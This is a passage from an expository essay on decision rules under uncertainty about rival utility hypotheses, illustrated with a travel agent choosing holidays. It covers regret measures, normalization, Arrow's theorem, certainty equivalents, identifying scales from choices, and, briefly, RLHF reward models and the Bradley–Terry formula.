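The safety net example works because there is a fact about whether the two people are half as well off. There may be no such fact about the travel agent's hypotheses. Suppose someone suggests that the client's preferences under B are twice as strong as the table implies. Doubling every utility under B doesn't change how B ranks lotteries. If B is only that ranking, the original and doubled tables describe the same hypothesis, so there is no real change for a rule to respond to.

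Economists who study behaviour often think of utility similarly. The 2002 survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers describes an approach that treats a utility function as just shorthand for a person's preferences.

Nebel instead assumes that there are degrees to which things are good for people, and explicitly sets aside the view that some things are better than others but there are no degrees of goodness. The travel agent has been given only rankings of lotteries. It can specify a yardstick only by naming outcomes, such as the beach and the city break, and the rankings give no reason to choose one pair of outcomes over another.

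Nebel also rejects some rules that depend too heavily on arbitrary numbers. One such rule represents each person's ranking of sure outcomes with a particular utility function, then adds the utilities. Nebel compares this to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches. An agent that applies maximin directly to 10, 6, 0 and 0, 4, 9 does something similar but less extreme, because it invents only a zero and a unit for each hypothesis rather than the size of every gap between outcomes.

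This reply to Nebel and to Morreau and Weymark works only when the hypotheses are bare rankings. If A and B predicted how many days of the holiday the client would enjoy, both columns would be in days, so they would share a zero and a unit. The agent could then sensibly insist on a package with at least two enjoyable days under either hypothesis.

### What would count as evidence for a comparison?

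Morreau and Weymark would accept a grading scheme with a fixed meaning, and defenders of invariance could too, because the meaning of the grades doesn't depend on the decision rule. One example is a university's rule that an A requires outstanding mastery and independent thought. Similarly, a travel agency could define an excellent holiday as one that clients still talk about a year later, and apply this definition whichever taste the client has. Such a definition would support comparisons of levels. Comparing gains would take more, such as evidence that one step up in grade is worth the same as another.

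They disagree about cases where no such evidence exists. Nebel considers an argument for invariance from observation. Perhaps we can tell how good something is only by comparing it with other things. If so, no observation could distinguish a table from a version with every gap doubled, just as perhaps no measurement could reveal that everything in the universe had doubled in mass. Someone persuaded by this argument would accept a comparison only if something other than the decision rule could distinguish the two tables.

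Nebel would also accept judgments about which options are better. We can use the known laws of physics to work out which changes are undetectable, but we are still trying to find the laws of ethics, so a confident judgment about a particular case can be evidence about those laws and any thresholds or yardsticks they contain.

Suppose the travel agent is sure that it should book the trek if only the beach and the trek are on sale. Minimax regret selects the trek in that case only if a unit under B counts for more than 10/9 of a unit under A. With all three packages on sale, it selects the beach only if a unit under B counts for less than 4/9 of a unit under A, so the agent's judgment about two packages also rules out the beach when there are three.

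A defender of invariance can answer that the agent's only basis for its confidence is an assumption about the units, which is what the agent was trying to justify. This seems a good answer when the agent has only one such judgment. It is weaker if the agent has confident judgments about many different menus and a single exchange rate fits them all, because that agreement would need an explanation.

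Nebel adds that a difference can be real even if nobody could detect it. We might be unable to tell whether the external world exists or a demon is deceiving us, but these are still different possibilities. Nebel grants that undetectable facts make a theory less simple, and that this counts against the theory when other things are equal. Even if there is a true exchange rate between A and B, though, the travel agent can't use it to book a holiday without some way of finding out what it is.

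## Can a worst-case rule ignore both shifts and scales?

The travel agent wouldn't have to find an exchange rate between A and B if its decision rule ignored both the zero and the unit of each hypothesis. Some rules do this, but a theorem from welfare economics leaves little choice among them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the first version in 1951 for people whose preferences are only rankings. Sen extended it in 1970 to people with utility functions, each with its own zero and unit.

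Applied to utility hypotheses, the theorem concerns rules that give a complete ranking of at least three options on every possible table. Suppose such a rule is invariant under separate affine rescaling and ranks one option above another whenever the first is better under every hypothesis (weak Pareto). Suppose also that its ranking of two options depends only on the utilities of those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Then the rule is what Arrow called a dictatorship, meaning that whenever one particular hypothesis, the same hypothesis for every table, puts one option strictly above another, so does the rule, whatever the other hypotheses imply.

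### Why only one hypothesis can count

An affine rescaling can turn any two unequal utilities into any other two in the same order. To turn u and v into s and t, where u < v and s < t, we use the scale a = (t − s)/(v − u) and the shift b = s − a·u. A gives the city break 6 and the beach 10, for example. Dividing these by 4 and then subtracting 1.5 gives 0 and 1, while multiplying them by 248.5 and then subtracting 1,485 gives 6 and 1,000.

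In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) use this step to show that cardinal utilities are no more useful than rankings to a rule that compares two options at a time. The utilities of all three options would contain more information, because under A the city break is 60 per cent of the way from the trek to the beach in any units. But independence prevents the rule from using the trek when it compares the other two, so it can use only which of them is better under each hypothesis.

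With two hypotheses, dictatorship follows in a few steps. Suppose A ranks the beach above the city break, B ranks them the other way round, and the rule ranks the beach higher. It must then do so on every table where A and B disagree in this way, including one where A's order is beach, city break, trek and B's is city break, trek, beach. On that table the rule ranks the city break above the trek, because both hypotheses do. It therefore ranks the beach above the trek too, although B ranks them the other way round. So the rule also follows A whenever A ranks the beach above the trek and B disagrees, and similar steps cover every other disagreement.

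Tying the beach with the city break leads to a contradiction. On the same table, the beach would still rank above the trek, so the rule would follow A on that pair. The same steps would then lead back to the first pair and put the beach above the city break, which contradicts the tie. If the rule ranks the city break above the beach instead, it always follows B.

d'Aspremont and Gevers give a proof for any number of hypotheses. If a rule satisfies independence and weak Pareto and ignores separate shifts, then there are fixed weights for which it must rank one option above another whenever the first has a higher weighted sum of utilities. If two hypotheses, A and B, both had positive weights, a gain under A could outweigh a loss under B, and multiplying the utilities under B by a large enough number would reverse the ranking. A rule that also ignores separate scales can't allow that reversal,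 so only one hypothesis can have a positive weight.

An agent with such a rule would book the beach if it followed A and the trek if it followed B, and it would have no reason to choose one hypothesis over the other. It could break ties using the hypothesis it doesn't follow, but Blackorby and Bossert's version of the theorem also requires continuity, which rules this out.

A cautious rule that ignores both shifts and scales must therefore drop one of the theorem's assumptions. Unanimity drops the assumption that the ranking is complete. The alternative is to let the comparison between two options depend on how the hypotheses rate something other than those two options.

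### Regret as a share of the best utility

Relative regret divides regret by the utility of the best option, so rescaling a utility function doesn't affect it, but shifting one can. For example, adding 100 to B changes the relative regret rule's choice from the city break to the beach.

Database researchers call the same measure the *regret ratio*. *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Qi, Zuo and colleagues, 2018) describes an online shop that can show only a few of its computers on the front page. The shop doesn't know its customers' utility functions, so it looks for the selection whose worst-case regret ratio is smallest. One customer would get a utility of 41.15 from the best computer on the front page and 45.85 from the best in stock, a regret ratio of about 10 per cent.

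The measure is also *stable*, which means adding options that no utility function ranks first doesn't change the result. A car dealer therefore can't manipulate the selection by adding uninteresting cars to the database, as *Getting more from the skyline operator through restricted skylines, regret minimizing sets* (2022) points out.

In *Rank-Regret Minimization*, Xiao and Li (2021) object to the regret ratio's sensitivity to shifts, since attributes such as temperature and altitude have no fixed zero. In their example, a program chooses among seven items scored on two attributes, each with a top score of 1. It picks an item with scores of 0.79 and 0.6, whose largest regret ratio is 40 per cent. Adding 4 to every score on the second attribute makes it pick an item that originally scored 1 and 0. That item is still the worst on the second attribute, but the scores there now run from 4 to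 5, so it falls only 20 per cent short of the top score, while the original pick falls 21 per cent short on the first attribute.

Relative regret would make sense for the travel agent if each hypothesis had a natural zero, such as a holiday with no value at all. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out more generally that a rule which allows each person a separate unit but not a separate zero still relies on a comparison between people, because the zero means the same thing for everyone.

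### Counting places instead of utilities

Xiao and Li instead measure regret by rank. The travel agent would choose the package whose worst rank across the hypotheses is best. The city break comes second under both hypotheses, while the beach and the trek each come last under one, so the agent would choose the city break. No rescaling or other increasing transformation of a hypothesis can change this choice.

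But a seller can change the agent's choice by listing inferior products. Suppose the agency adds two treks, one worth −1 under A and 8 under B, the other worth −2 under A and 7 under B. Both are worse than the original trek under both hypotheses. They push the city break to fourth place under B, while the original trek is still third under A, so the agent now books the original trek.

Ranks also leave out how much better one package is than another. If the city break were worth only 0.1 under each hypothesis, it would still come second under both and win from the original menu, even though a coin toss between the beach and the trek would be worth 5 under A and 4.5 under B.

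### Regret as a share of the range

Turner proposes *proportional regret*, which keeps the sizes of gains. It divides an option's regret under h by the gap between the best and worst available options under h:

[max u_h(d′) − u_h(d)] / [max u_h(d′) − min u_h(d′)].

Proportional regret runs from 0 for the best option under h to 1 for the worst. If all the options have the same utility under h, it is 0. A shift cancels within each bracket, and a scale cancels from the fraction because it multiplies both brackets.

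| Option | Proportional regret under A | Proportional regret under B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y (city) | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| z (trek) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The city break has the smallest worst case. Adding 100 to B or multiplying B by 10 leaves every number in the table unchanged.

Turner uses the measure to ask how well an AI agent can do when its designers are unsure which reward function they want. If the candidates include a function and a reversed copy of it, a policy's proportional regrets under the two add up to 1, so its worst case is at least 1/2. For example, the reverse of A gives the three packages 0, 4 and 10. The city break then has a proportional regret of 0.4 under A and 0.6 under the reverse. A coin toss between the beach and the trek achieves 0.5 under both.

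The worst case can be much better if a supervisor can later correct the agent. Suppose the supervisor switches the agent to the best policy after t steps, when the agent could still certainly return to its starting state within k steps. Turner proves that the agent's proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, the limit is just under 10 per cent.

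### After range normalization, the two rules coincide

*Range normalization* rescales each hypothesis so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The normalized utility of d under h is

n_h(d) = [u_h(d) − min u_h(d′)] / [max u_h(d′) − min u_h(d′)].

*After range normalization, maximin and minimax regret rank the options identically on every table.* The best option under each hypothesis now scores 1, so the regret of d under h is 1 − n_h(d). The largest regret of d is therefore 1 minus its lowest normalized utility, so ranking options from highest to lowest minimum utility gives the same order, including ties, as ranking them from smallest to largest maximum regret.

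The quantity 1 − n_h(d) is also d's proportional regret, so minimizing the largest proportional regret gives the same ranking again. The city break's lowest normalized utility is 4/9, so its largest proportional regret is 5/9. If a hypothesis gives every option the same utility, the range is zero and we can't divide by it. We can then give every option a normalized utility of 1, which matches Turner's convention that none of them has any regret.

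Normalization still compares hypotheses. It treats the best option under A as being as good as the best under B, and the worst under A as being as bad as the worst under B. On the original table, A's range is 10 and B's is 9, so one unit under B counts as 10/9 of a unit under A. Minimax regret would rank the packages the same way on the normalized utilities as on the original table with B multiplied by 10/9. The menu determines this exchange rate, so the agent doesn't have to supply it.

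### A bad option can change the exchange rate

Suppose the agency adds a coach tour (e) that starts at five every morning. It is worth −90 under A, because it is exhausting, and 0 under B, because it offers no adventure. All three original packages are better under A and at least as good under B, so no sensible agent would book the tour.

| Option | A | B | Normalized A | Normalized B | Lowest normalized utility | Largest ordinary regret |
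|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| y (city) | 6 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 5 |
| z (trek) | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| e (coach tour) | −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The normalized rule switches from the city break to the trek. Ordinary minimax regret and relative regret both stay with the city break.

The coach tour widens A's range from 10 to 100, so one unit under B now counts as about 11 units under A. The trek's disadvantage under A shrinks from the whole range to a tenth of it. The tour would still have its effect with any utility below −8 under A, as long as its utility under B stayed at 0.

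Adding a new best option can also change the normalized rule's choice, as it can under ordinary minimax regret. For example, adding the polar expedition instead of the coach tour changes its choice from the city break to the trek. The normalized rule depends on both the best and worst available options because it measures from both ends of the range.

Arrow made the same objection to *relative utilitarianism*, which adds up the normalized utilities. On the original menu, the totals are 1 for the beach, 1.04 for the city break and 1 for the trek. Adding the coach tour changes the totals to 1, 1.40 and 1.90, so the trek wins by this rule too. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection loses its force if the set of alternatives always includes the worst imaginable outcome for each person. The range would then stay the same whichever options were available.

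For the travel agent, this would mean normalizing over a fixed catalogue of holidays rather than today's menu. Adding the coach tour to the menu, or selling out of it, would then make no difference. But the agent would have to decide whether the catalogue includes the coach tour, and that choice would set the exchange rate between the utility functions. From the original menu, the agent would book the trek if the catalogue includes the tour and the city break if it doesn't.

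### One reference option is not enough

John Nash's 1950 bargaining rule ignores both shifts and scales using a single reference option. It applies to options that are better than the reference under every hypothesis. For each of these options, we multiply together its gains over the reference under each hypothesis. The rule selects the option with the largest product.

Suppose the reference is losing the money and getting no holiday, worth −10 under both hypotheses on the original scales (the two values don't have to be equal). The products are 200 for the beach, 224 for the city break and 190 for the trek. Doubling B doubles all three products, and a shift moves the reference and the packages by the same amount, so the city break still wins.

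Nash's rule is not a worst-case rule, though, and no worst-case rule can ignore both shifts and scales in this way. Taking logarithms of the gains turns separate scales into separate shifts and the product into a sum. The theorem that singles out the sum among rules that ignore shifts therefore singles out the product among rules that ignore scales. Any other complete ranking that looks only at the gains over one reference option must treat the hypotheses unequally, violate weak Pareto or depend on the units.

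### Measuring every option against money

A rule can also ignore shifts and scales by converting utilities into a unit that has the same value under every hypothesis. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, do this for lotteries over money. Their decision-maker has several possible utility functions, all of which increase with money. Under each function v, a lottery p has a *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that is as good as the lottery. This amount is c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p(v)), where E_p(v) is the lottery's expected utility. The decision-maker values the lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent.

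Take a gamble with equal chances of $0 and $100. Under the linear function v(x) = x, its expected utility is 50, so its certainty equivalent is $50. Under the square-root function v(x) = √x, its expected utility is half of 10, or 5, which is the utility of a sure $25. A decision-maker who is unsure between the two functions and uses the lower certainty equivalent therefore values the gamble at $25.

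Rescaling a function doesn't change this. If we replace √x by 3√x + 7, the gamble's expected utility and the utility of a sure $25 both become 22. But plain maximin over expected utilities, which Fabio Maccheroni studied in 2002, depends on the units. It ranks a sure $30 above the gamble, because their lowest utilities are about 5.5 and 5. If we multiply the square-root function by 100, the lowest utilities become 30 and 50, so the gamble ranks higher.

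If $0 and $100 are the worst and best outcomes, range normalization gives the gamble a score of 0.5 under both utility functions and a sure $30 a score of 0.3 under the linear one. Normalized maximin therefore selects the gamble, while the certainty-equivalent rule selects the $30. Shifting or rescaling either utility function changes neither choice, so invariance is not a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

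Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive their rule from unanimity. They start with the comparisons on which all the utility functions agree and require the decision-maker to choose a sure amount over a lottery unless every function ranks the lottery at least as high. The functions disagree about the gamble and the sure $30, so the decision-maker takes the $30. The ranking by lowest certainty equivalent is the only complete ranking that meets this requirement and some basic conditions, such as preferring more money to less.

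The resulting choices can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, even though choices based on any one of the functions satisfy it. One of the paper's examples uses the functions −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. The lowest certainty equivalent of an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is about $2,904, so the decision-maker prefers a sure $3,000. Dividing both chances of winning by four reverses the preference, because the lowest certainty equivalent is about $535 for a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and about $530 for a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. People often choose this way in experiments, which is a reason to use the rule to describe behaviour but not necessarily to follow it.

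*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) drops the requirement that each candidate preference follow expected utility. It shows that every preference over money lotteries can then be represented as choosing by the lowest certainty equivalent among the candidates, provided that the preference favours more money and gives each lottery a certainty equivalent. The rule therefore restricts behaviour only if we also restrict the candidates.

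### Choosing the yardstick

The travel agent could apply the same idea by asking what cash refund would be as good as each package. Suppose that if A is right, the amounts are £900 for the beach, £580 for the city break and £100 for the trek. If B is right, they are £200, £600 and £1,100. The lowest amounts for each package are £200, £580 and £100, so the agent books the city break. Changing the zero or unit of either hypothesis's utility function doesn't affect these amounts, and neither does adding the coach tour to the options.

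The rule still violates independence in the theorem's sense, because the ranking of two packages depends on the value of cash under each hypothesis. It also assumes that a given refund would be equally good for the client whether A or B is right. This assumption is natural when the candidate functions differ only in the attitude to financial risk they represent, but less so when they describe clients with different tastes.

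Suppose the agent instead measures value in extra days off work. A day off is worth £200 to a client who wants a rest and £50 to one who wants an adventure.

| Option | Days off under A | Days off under B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| y (city) | 2.9 | 12 | 2.9 |
| z (trek) | 0.5 | 22 | 0.5 |

The agent now books the beach. Cash and days off can't both have the same value under A as under B, because the exchange rate between them differs. The client's preferences under each hypothesis determine that rate, but they don't determine whether cash, days off, or neither has the same value under both.

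### What each rule requires

| Rule | Ignores separate shifts | Ignores separate scales | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | no | no | needs a common zero and unit |
| Minimax regret | yes | no | needs a common unit; new best options can change the choice |
| Relative regret | no | yes | needs a meaningful zero; new best options can change the choice |
| Best worst rank | yes | yes | ignores the sizes of gains; inferior options can change the choice |
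| Proportional regret, or either worst-case rule after range normalization | yes | yes | new best or worst options can change the choice |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | yes | yes | needs a yardstick with the same value under every hypothesis |
| Unanimity | yes | yes | leaves many options unranked |
| Following one hypothesis | yes | yes | ignores the others, except perhaps to break ties |

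## Can credences or observed choices supply the missing scales?

None of these rules uses probabilities. If the travel agent can judge how likely each hypothesis is, it has another way to decide. It can multiply each package's utility under a hypothesis by its *credence* in that hypothesis, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and book the package with the highest total. With credences p_A and p_B, package d scores

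p_A·u_A(d) + p_B·u_B(d).

As with the sum rule, adding a constant to a utility function does not change how this rule ranks the options. Multiplying u_B by k turns the second term into p_B·k·u_B(d), so the credence and the scale affect the score only through their product.

| Option | Equal credences | Equal credences, B doubled | Credences 1/3 and 2/3, B unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (beach) | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
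| y (city) | 5 | 7 | 4.67 |
| z (trek) | 4.5 | 9 | 6 |

Each number in the last column is two-thirds of the number to its left, so those two columns rank the packages identically. Doubling B moves the trek from last place to first, although the agent's opinion of the client hasn't changed.

In general the booking depends only on w = k·p_B/p_A. The agent books the beach if w is below 1, the city break if w is between 1 and 1.2, and the trek if w is above 1.2. Even an agent that is 99 per cent sure of A books the trek if k is 120. An agent that switches from a worst-case rule to expected utility therefore still needs unit comparisons, because a credence measures how likely B is, not how much the client stands to gain or lose if B is right.

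Averaging regrets instead of utilities does not help either. As Halpern and Leung (2018) point out in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, minimizing expected regret gives the same ranking as maximizing expected utility. An option's expected regret is the average of the best available utilities, which is the same for every option, minus the option's own expected utility.

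### Weighted regret

Halpern and Leung propose a rule that lies between minimax regret and expected utility. In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes to a banquet falls down some stairs. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten. One has broken if the stairs are ten feet high, and ten if they are fifteen feet high. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and check, at some loss of utility.

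| Act | Utility if one broke | Utility if ten broke | Largest regret | Largest weighted regret after good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,900 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Minimax regret selects checking. A passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has probability 0.9 if one cupcake broke and about 0.35 if ten did. Ordinary minimax regret cannot use this information, because both hypotheses remain possible.

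*Minimax weighted expected regret* gives each probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with the largest weight equal to 1. For each option, the agent multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight. The agent then chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of the evidence under that distribution, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 again. The passer-by's report lowers the weight on ten broken cupcakes to about 0.39, so the robot continues.

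If every weight is 1 and there is one distribution for each hypothesis, assigning it probability 1, this rule is ordinary minimax regret. If there is only one distribution, the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

The travel agent could use the rule too. Suppose it finds a photograph of the client on a sun lounger, which is 2.5 times as likely under A as under B. The weight on B falls from 1 to 0.4. The largest weighted regrets are then 3.6 for the beach, 4 for the city break and 10 for the trek, so the agent switches from the city break to the beach. But if it had recorded B's utilities as 0, 8, 18, the largest weighted regrets would be 7.2, 4 and 10, and it would stay with the city break. The evidence determines how much the weight on B changes, but the starting weight of 1 is meaningful only once we have chosen a unit for B's utilities.

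More evidence would eventually make the unit unimportant, but the travel agent has to book today, before that evidence is available. Halpern and Leung note that when observations come from a stable source, the weights almost surely concentrate on the distributions closest to the true one. An agent that kept learning about the client would end up following the right hypothesis, whatever finite scale it had used.

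Halpern and Leung also prove that an agent's preferences determine the weights, up to differences that never affect a choice. Their proof assumes a single utility function that applies in every state. The robot has one, because the client's attitude to broken cupcakes doesn't depend on the height of the stairs. The travel agent has no such function, so halving B's weight is indistinguishable from halving B's utilities.

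### Reading scales from expected-utility choices

An observer could try to infer which scales an agent already uses, rather than ask which ones it should use. Economists have studied a version of this problem for people whose utilities vary with the state of the world, as they may in health insurance.

Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, considers a contract that leaves the buyer with f_I if they get injured and f_H if they stay healthy. If the buyer thinks injury has probability 0.5, the contract is worth 0.5·u_I(f_I) + 0.5·u_H(f_H). For any other probability p strictly between 0 and 1, this equals

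p·[(0.5/p)·u_I(f_I)] + (1 − p)·[(0.5/(1 − p))·u_H(f_H)].

With p = 0.1, the formula describes someone who thinks injury is much less likely but whose utilities when injured are five times as large. Both people would buy the same insurance, so an observer can't tell from the purchase whether the buyer thinks injury is more likely or has larger utilities when injured.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that the difficulty extends to Savage's theory, which seems to extract a unique probability from a person's choices. The probability is unique only if we assume that utility doesn't vary with the state, and choices can't confirm this assumption. In one of Baccelli's examples, pounds and dollars will have equal value if some event happens, and a dollar will be worth two pounds if it doesn't. Someone who bets on the event as if its probability were 1/2 when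 the prizes are in pounds will bet as if it were 1/3 when they are in dollars. The probability we infer depends on which currency we treat as having a constant value.

In the same way, an observer who offered the travel agent enough lotteries could work out only w. A value of 1.5 could come from equal credences with B's utilities multiplied by 1.5, or from a credence of 0.6 in B with no multiplier.

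Riedener (2021) applies the theory of state-dependent utility to moral uncertainty, treating rival theories of value as the states. It separates credence from scale by using a richer ranking, which covers prospects that differ in how likely each theory is to be true. For example, the ranking compares helping an animal when one theory is certain with helping it when another is certain. Since the prospects specify the probabilities, a change of scale can be distinguished from a change of credence. If this ranking and each theory satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the ranking respects any agreement among the theories, then the utilities for all the theories are unique up to one common rescaling.

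However, as Riedener acknowledges, nobody can face a choice between such prospects. The travel agent can choose the client's holiday but not whether the client wants a rest. The extra comparisons have to come from judgments about which prospects are better, so they don't help someone who can only observe what the agent books.

### Why cautious choices reveal more

An expected-utility maximizer always trades gains in one state against gains in another at the same rate. A cautious agent's rate can vary, so an observer can learn more from its choices.

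Suppose the insurance buyer values a contract at the lower of u_I(f_I) and u_H(f_H). They start with £100 and can give up 25p when healthy for each extra £1 when injured. They choose £40 of cover, which leaves them with £140 if injured and £90 if healthy. Less cover would make injury the worse case, and more would make health the worse case. The purchase therefore shows that £140 when injured is exactly as good for this buyer as £90 when healthy, which is a level comparison.

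An observer can recover the travel agent's scales similarly if it uses maximin and books at random when that helps. Let A stay at 10, 6, 0, and let the agent's utilities for B be k times the original numbers plus c, where the observer knows neither k nor c. With only the beach and the trek on sale, the agent books the trek with probability 10/19. With only the city break and the trek on sale, it books the trek with probability 2/11. Each of these lotteries must be worth the same under both hypotheses, since otherwise the agent could raise the lower utility by changing the probabilities. This gives two equations:

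90/19 = k·(90/19) + c

54/11 = k·(54/11) + c.

The only solution is k = 1 and c = 0. An agent that had added 1 to B would have chosen probabilities of 9/19 and 1/11 instead.

Minimax regret ignores shifts, so an agent's choices under it reveal only k. By the earlier formula for randomized bookings, the agent books the trek instead of the beach with probability 9k/(10 + 9k). A probability of 9/19 therefore means that k is 1, and 9/14 means that k is 2.

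In Mononen's second insurance example, the buyer adds a separate constant to the utility in each state before taking the lower result. One purchase no longer shows that the two utilities are equal, because the constants could offset a difference between them. But a second purchase at a different level of wealth shows that utility changes by the same amount in both states between the two purchases. Minimax regret works the same way on a fixed menu, where each hypothesis's constant is minus the highest utility available under that hypothesis.

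### When the scales are unique

Mononen proves general versions of both results. One theorem covers rules such as *maxmin expected utility*, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the agent's set of probability distributions. If the set is wide enough, choices determine the set uniquely and the utilities up to one scale and one shift shared by all the states. Another theorem covers *variational* rules, which add a separate number to the expected utility under each distribution. For these rules, choices determine the utilities up to one scale shared by all the states and a separate shift for each state.

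Both theorems require *full-dimensional* uncertainty. With two states, any range of probabilities is enough, but with more states the set of probabilities must have some width in every direction. This can also be tested using only choices. If two options remain equally good whenever the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third option, they must also be equally good in each state separately.

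Suppose the travel agent's credence in B ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and it uses maxmin expected utility. When an option is worth more under A than under B, its lowest expected utility comes from a credence of 0.6 in B, so a unit under B counts for 1.5 units under A. When the option is worth more under B, its lowest expected utility comes from a credence of 0.4, so a unit under B counts for only 2/3 of a unit under A. The rate changes where the two utilities are equal. An observer who finds two such points can work out k and c, then use the two rates to work out the credences 0.6 and 0.4. With a single credence, the rate never changes, so the observer can't find k and c this way.

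The condition can also hold for some hypotheses and fail for others. Suppose an agent is certain that A has probability 1/2 but unsure how the other half divides between B and C. Mononen's theorem on partial identification implies that the agent's choices reveal B's unit relative to C's, but not A's relative to either.

Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* applies the result to a planner who ranks options for a group of people. In John Harsanyi's 1955 theory, the planner maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Critics objected that these weights have no meaning of their own, because doubling a person's weight has the same effect as doubling that person's utilities. Mononen's planner has a set of possible weightings and ranks options by the lowest weighted sum. Choices then reveal both the weights and the utilities if the options are varied enough and every transfer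 from one person to another changes the planner's valuation in some situation. The pure average fails this second condition, but a rule that gives 99 per cent of its weight to the average utility and 1 per cent to the lowest meets it.

Some agents with a wide set of distributions still reveal very little. If A gives every option a lower number than B does, maximin ranks the options by A's numbers on every menu, so the observer learns only that B's numbers are higher.

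Cautious agents use different probability distributions for different options, and a rescaling that makes one distribution look like another will usually fail to do the same for a second. Baccelli concludes that, with n states, n linearly independent distributions are enough to rule out any alternative scales, assuming that utilities don't depend on the option chosen. Mononen gives a counterexample in which an agent facing two states uses the probabilities (1/2, 1/2) for every option except the one that pays 0 in both states, for which it uses (1, 0). That option is worth 0 under either distribution, so the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would, and its scales are not unique. Mononen avoids this problem by working with the smallest set of distributions that represents the agent's choices.

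### Hill's best and worst outcomes

Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, allows for uncertainty about tastes as well as probabilities. Someone buying health insurance may not know how likely an illness is or how bad it would be. Hill's model values an option f at

min over p in C of Σ p(s)·[min over u in U(s) of u(f(s))],

where C is a set of probability distributions and U(s) is the set of utility functions the person considers possible in state s. Hill proves that choices satisfying certain axioms determine C uniquely. Once we remove any superfluous utility functions, they also determine the utilities up to one scale and one shift for all the states.

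Hill's model sets a common scale by giving the best outcome the same utility in every state, and doing likewise for the worst. This is range normalization over all possible outcomes, rather than just the outcomes of the options currently available.

For a cautious agent, Hill's axioms make this more than a convention. One axiom applies to options whose outcome in each state is as good as some lottery between that state's best and worst outcomes. If two such options are each mixed in the same proportion with an option that gives the best outcome in every state, their order must not change.

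Maximin on the travel agent's original numbers violates this axiom. Suppose the agency lets clients choose their holiday on arrival, an option worth 10 under A and 9 under B. Maximin ranks an option worth 5 under A and 9 under B equal to one worth 10 under A and 5 under B. Mixing each half-and-half with the choice on arrival gives 7.5 and 9 for the first and 10 and 7 for the second, so maximin now prefers the first mixture. After range normalization, the choice on arrival is worth 1 under both hypotheses, so mixing it in never changes maximin's ranking. Mononen's theorems don't require the best outcomes to be equally good, so they also apply to an agent that uses the original numbers.

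An expected-utility maximizer satisfies this axiom whatever its scales are. Its choices would fit other scales just as well, so Hill's model assigns it a unique probability only because the model requires the best outcomes to be equally good and the worst outcomes to be equally bad.

### What an observer can and can't learn

Choices can reveal a utility function's zero or unit only if changing it would change some choice. Maximin depends on both, so choices made by that rule can reveal both, while choices made by proportional regret reveal neither because that rule is unaffected by either. Even when a rule depends on a scale, its choices may not reveal it, because another part of the rule may compensate. In expected utility, for example, a change in credence can cancel a change of scale.

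Halpern and Leung's weights create the same ambiguity in a worst-case rule, because a utility function's scale multiplies its regrets just as a weight does. An observer who sees a 9/14 chance of booking the trek can therefore infer that k is 2 only if they know that the agent weights A and B equally. Otherwise, they can infer only that B's scale times its relative weight is 2.

Baccelli raises a related doubt about probabilities inferred from choices. A wide set of distributions could reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a lack of evidence, so the set may combine beliefs with attitudes.

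Even when the scales are unique, they are the scales the agent acts on, and these may be wrong. Suppose two agencies use minimax regret with equal weights for the same client, but the second enters B's utilities on a scale twice as large. When the city break sells out, the first agency books the trek with probability 9/19 and the second with probability 9/14. An observer can tell from the bookings that the second agency counts gains under B double, but not which agency treats the client correctly, or whether there is a correct treatment at all. Similarly, the comparisons Mononen recovers from a planner's choices show how the planner weighs people's gains and losses, which may not match how much those gains and losses matter to the people themselves.

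An agent also can't find its scales by watching its own choices. The travel agent needs values for k and c before it can apply maximin, so studying its own bookings would only give it back the values it started with. It could learn more from the bookings of a colleague who has spent years seeing how clients react. If a single pair of values fitted all those bookings, the agent could adopt that pair, but it would also take on any mistakes the colleague makes in comparing the two kinds of client.

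## What zero point and unit does a learned reward model have?

Developers of language models also have to infer what people want from their choices. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a number, to these choices and train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Several reward models can fit the same choices about equally well, and different groups of annotators can want different things. A cautious developer may therefore have several reward models, each a utility hypothesis, and apply a worst-case rule to them.

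Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ equals 1/2 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

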